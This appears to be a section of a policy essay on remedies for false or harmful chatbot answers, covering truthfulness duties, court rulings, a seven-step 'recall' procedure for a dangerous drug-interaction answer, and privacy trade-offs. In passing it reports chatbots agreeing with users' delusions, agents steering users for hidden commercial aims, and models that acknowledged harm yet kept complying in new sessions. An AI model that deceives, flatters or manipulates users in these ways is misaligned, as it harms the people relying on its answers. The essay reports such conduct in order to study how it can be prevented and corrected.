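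Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI* reports that Wachter and colleagues want to use transparency and public involvement to avoid centralised private control of truth. Their best argument is that developers already decide what counts as true when they choose the training data and hire the people who rate answers, usually out of public view. Public control would be more open, but a government that dislikes an accurate answer about its own record is a worse judge than most companies.

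The objections are much weaker when the duty covers only subjects on which an accountable body already publishes an answer, such as drug interactions and voting deadlines. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) describes a discussion whose participants also preferred rules for specific sectors to broad "truthfulness obligations". They thought that official standards for identifying misinformation would face serious challenges under the US constitution's protection of free speech. A narrow duty would cover the woman's question about two medicines, but not a companion app's agreement that the neighbours are spying, because no official source publishes an answer to that.

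### Correcting an error that has already reached people

Some courts have required companies to act once they know about a falsehood. Wachter and colleagues describe a German case in which Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed in a businessman's name. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google did not have to filter its suggestions in advance, but did have to act once it learned of an infringement and prevent similar ones. Wachter and colleagues compare this to retraining a language model to correct known errors. They doubt that the ruling extends to falsehoods that don't damage anyone's reputation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that US defamation law can deal with language models without new legislation, and cites Eugene Volokh's work on a duty to stop distributing one's own libels.

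These duties protect future readers, but people who have already read the falsehood may go on believing it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examines how companies responded to real incidents. Air Canada noted the mistake about bereavement fares so that it could update its chatbot, and agreed to pay Moffatt after losing the case. Google announced a programme of outside testers after its chatbot Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional video. The account of the Air Canada case mentions no search for other passengers who had received the same answer.

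A user can't fix the problem by correcting the chatbot, because a correction in one conversation does not change the model that answers the next one. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told models that their replies were harmful. Four models that rarely refused requests acknowledged the harm in all 6,377 corrected sessions. When the researchers sent the original prompts again in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, those models still complied at least 99% of the time. The experiment concerned harmful replies rather than factual errors, but the same reason applies to both.

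### How a recall could work

Manufacturers recall faulty cars and medicines, and an AI company could do something similar for a dangerous answer. Suppose a pharmacist tells the company that its chatbot has been calling the woman's two medicines safe together. It could respond in seven steps:

1. *Decide whether the error justifies a recall.* A painter's wrong birth year does not, however many people read it. A dangerous drug combination does, even if only a dozen people did.
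2. *Stop the error and preserve the evidence.* The company blocks the false answer, suspends automatic deletion of relevant logs, and saves the model version and system prompt.
3. *Find the affected conversations.* Software searches for both medicines under all their brand names and common misspellings. People then check a sample of the matches, and a sample of near-misses to see what the search overlooked.
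4. *Contact the users.* Whoever holds the account details, often the deployer, sends a message and shows a notice in the app.
5. *State the error and give the right answer.* The notice explains that the earlier answer was false, links to an official source, and tells anyone who has taken both medicines what to do. It also asks readers to pass the correction on to anyone they told.
6. *Test the fix.* The company asks the question in many different ways. If 300 independent runs produce no false answer, it can be 95% confident that the error rate for such questions is below about 1%.
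7. *Record what happened.* The record includes how many people the company identified, contacted and failed to reach.

The EU's Code of Practice offers a model for the last step. The European Commission lists what a report on a serious incident should contain, including the incident's dates, the harm, the chain of events, the outputs that contributed and the company's response. The initial report is due within 10 days of the company learning that its model was involved in a death, or 15 days for serious harm to health. The company keeps its records for at least five years. These reports go to the authorities, so a recall would need a separate duty to tell the users.

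Responsibility for the notice also has to be clear, or the developer and deployer may each wait for the other. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues) argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated harm that an AI agent directly causes. A recall rule could apply this principle by requiring the deployer to send the notice and the developer to supply the correction.

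The best evidence that a correction can work comes from Costello and colleagues, but they corrected people in conversation and within minutes. A recall notice might arrive weeks later and be only three sentences long. The company could test how well its notice works by asking a sample of recipients, a week after they receive it, whether the medicines are safe together.

Even a well-run recall will miss many people. Suppose 10,000 users received the false answer, and 2,000 of those conversations no longer exist because the users or the company deleted them. The company has contact details for 90% of the remaining 8,000 users, and half of the people it contacts read the notice. The correction reaches 3,600 people, or 36% of the original users. If one in five of the original users told one other person, another 2,000 people heard the falsehood. The company can't identify them, and only 720 of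 them would hear the correction even if every reader of the notice passed it on to the person they had told. The woman's brother would probably have a better chance of hearing about the error from a public warning or his pharmacist.

Keeping logs for longer would help with recalls but would put everyone's conversations at greater risk. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of this conflict between accountability and privacy. A company could limit the harm to privacy by having software search the logs and show staff only the matching passages. Or it could send every user's app the same list of corrections and have the app check it against chats stored on the device, so that the company never learns who matched. The notice can also invade privacy. If it names an antidepressant on a locked phone, the user's family may learn of an illness,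 so the notice should show the details only after the user signs in.

People would ignore the notices if there were too many, and a company that sent one for every falsehood from a popular chatbot might have to send a million a day. Companies also have an incentive to set the threshold for sending notices too high, because each notice is an admission that could help a claimant. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting the threshold for each subject and by providing that a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the Code does for its incident reports.

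### What each measure covers

This comparison assumes that companies comply with each measure.

| Measure | Primary harm | Secondary harm | Lack of consent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Prevents some severe manipulation | Prevents what would have followed from it | No effect | Honest errors, and hidden instructions that a deployer adds later |
| Instruction to use only accurate claims | Reduces false claims | Reduces it indirectly | No effect | Selective use of facts, and deployers who leave the instruction out |
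| Visible uncertainty and source passages | Help users reject false answers | Help if users check before acting | No effect on hidden aims | Answers without a source, and users who don't check |
| Disclosure of commercial interests | Little effect on persuasion | Little effect unless users change their decision | Makes informed consent possible | Users who don't read the disclosure or have no alternative |
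| Duty of loyalty | Prevents steering by agents | Requires approval before some high-stakes actions | Removes or reveals the conflict of interest | Honest errors, and possibly advice that users carry out themselves |
| Duty to tell the truth | Reduces false and careless output | Reduces it indirectly | Little effect if the steering uses true statements | Disputed questions, and delusions that no official source addresses |
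| Notification and recall | Corrects beliefs after the fact | Prevents harm that has not yet happened | Could reveal past steering, but can't supply consent afterwards | Deleted logs, unread notices and people who heard second-hand |
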